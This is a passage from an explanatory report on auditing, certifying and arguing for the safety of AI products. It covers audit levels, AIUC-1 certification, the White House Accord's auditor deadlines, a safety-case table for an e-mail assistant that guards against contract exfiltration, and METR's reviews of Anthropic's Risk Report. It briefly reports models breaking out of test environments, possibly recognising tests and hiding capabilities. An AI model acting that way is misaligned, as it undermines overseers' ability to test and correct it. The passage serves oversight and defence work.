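Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither level was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon.

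An AAL, like an EAL, describes the evaluation, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Companies would still be tempted to advertise the level and leave out the conclusion, as vendors did with EAL4. The proposal offers some protection, because it would require audit reports to state their scope and reasoning. Findings would also lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, whereas a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 did not account for changes in the next service pack.

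A company that chooses and pays its auditor can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Under the proposal, AAL-2 auditors would therefore have to earn enough from other clients to do without that company's business, and AAL-3 auditors would take no payment from the companies they audit. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that would probably do such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, although these rules would make the work less comfortable for them.

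### Certificates for smaller suppliers

A start-up that sells an e-mail assistant will not spend $1 million on an audit. AIUC-1, the list of controls that Venables mentioned on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, is a more realistic option, and audit firms can check those controls as part of a SOC 2 examination. In October 2026, the AICPA and the standard's developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced a joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

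That is the sellers' own description, but the combination is sensible. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the certification adds technical tests of AI agents to the usual examination of controls, and that testers repeat them every quarter. A customer therefore gets evidence about both how the supplier works and how well the product resists attack. If the supplier changes its model the day after a test, though, the certificate could be out of date for almost three months.

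A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. The American company TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He attributed this to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the sites that gain most from it are those that customers would otherwise distrust.

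The firm can learn very little from a certification logo alone, but it can protect itself by asking any certified supplier for the full report. It should check which version of the product was tested, which attacks were tried, which parts were left out and what other business the auditor has with the supplier.

### Auditors by 31 December

The largest American developers have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

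- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. An auditor who starts on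 time may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Desai adds that the Accord does not define who may audit or what counts as independent. One company could comply by hiring a demanding auditor, and another by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits, so stricter rules would help her business. Her objection is still a good one, as the example of TRUSTe shows.

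The auditors will probably concentrate on how models behave, after a year in which several models broke out of their test environments. The firm probably won't learn from their reports whether an assistant built on one of these models leaks contracts.

### A safety case for the e-mail assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Unlike a certificate, a safety case includes the reasons for its conclusion, so readers can disagree with a particular step.

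A safety case starts with a *claim* precise enough that it could be false. "The assistant is secure" is too vague. The first supplier might claim that, for the next six months, an outsider who can send e-mail to the firm's staff but controls no approved address cannot use version 4.2 of the assistant to get a contract out of the company.

The *argument* then breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. A contract can't get out if everything that leaves the assistant goes to an approved address, the approved list contains only addresses that should be there, and the firm is running the version the supplier examined. For each smaller claim, the author supplies *evidence* and writes down the *doubts* that remain. Engineers often call these doubts defeaters, because any of them, if true, would defeat the argument.

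| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| On every route in the supplier's definition, data goes only to approved addresses | A machine-checked proof about the code that controls outgoing data | The processor or operating system may not behave as the proof assumes |
| The definition includes every route | Two testers spent three weeks looking for others. They found one, through calendar invitations, and the supplier extended the definition and the proof to cover it | A route that neither tester thought of |
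| The list contains only addresses that should be there | A comparison of all 400 changes with their approvals, and a failed attempt by a tester to edit the database | Two dishonest managers acting together |
| The firm runs the version that the supplier examined | Release-gate records, and a checksum of the installed program | A later update that bypasses the gate |

The first row depends on a design that keeps control of outgoing data outside the model, as CaMeL does. The proof then holds whichever model the supplier uses, so the safety case does not need an attack success rate for the model. The red team looks for any route for outgoing data that the safety case omits, which is a narrower job than the usual one of trying to show that the assistant resists all attacks.

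A reader can also estimate how far to trust the whole. Suppose the firm's engineer is 98% sure of the first row, 90% sure of the second, 95% sure of the third and 99% sure of the fourth. The probability that at least one row is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

2% + 10% + 5% + 1% = 18%

This limit holds even if the doubts are connected, for example because one careless team did all the work. The engineer can therefore be at least 82% sure of the main claim. The percentages are judgements, not measurements, but they show where more work would help. Improving the proof could remove at most two percentage points of doubt, whereas another team of testers looking for missing routes might remove several. If one row is mistaken, the argument no longer rules out a contract leaking, though a leak may still not happen.

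Process records are essential to this case, because the proof provides little assurance if a programmer can add an address to the list unnoticed. But the records can't replace the proof or the red team, since a supplier can approve every change properly and still ship a product that is open to attack through calendar invitations. Anyone who believes that only processes provide reliable assurance would have to discard the first two rows, and would then have less reason to trust the assistant.

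The case covers only the theft of contracts. The supplier has no proof for a claim about misleading summaries, so it would have to rely on its red team's results and the links to the original messages. The firm would be able to see that this case was weaker and why.

### When the case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The design had had this flaw for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified it.

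The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 after an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for some 30 years. They therefore treated the work as form-filling. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

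The supplier's case for its e-mail assistant could fail in the same way. Its engineers want to sell the product, so they will find it easier to collect evidence for the claim than to look for doubts, and a table with every cell filled looks convincing whatever the cells contain. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to find risks. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. The supplier could pay a separate team to attack the argument, with a reward for each new doubt that changes the product.

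### METR's review of a risk argument

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this type. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Some of these claims have several smaller ones beneath them. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report is 186 pages long, which is probably not short by Haddon-Cave's standards.

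In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

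The review concerned models that misbehave on their own, not attackers who misuse them, so the firm can't conclude anything from it about the security of an e-mail assistant. It is still a useful example of what a reviewer can add. Anthropic would have passed if METR had issued only a pass or a fail, but the written review shows that the argument relied on models being too weak to do great harm. The argument will lose that support as models improve.

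Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it involved less access than an AAL-1 audit would. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Reviewers with more access can raise different problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its section on AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so outside criticism can evidently improve a developer's argument. For the August report, METR saw extensive non-public data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low,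 but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside that review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. The firm could ask its suppliers for a similar arrangement, in which an expert chosen by the firm reads the full safety case under a confidentiality agreement and reports which claims the safety case supports.
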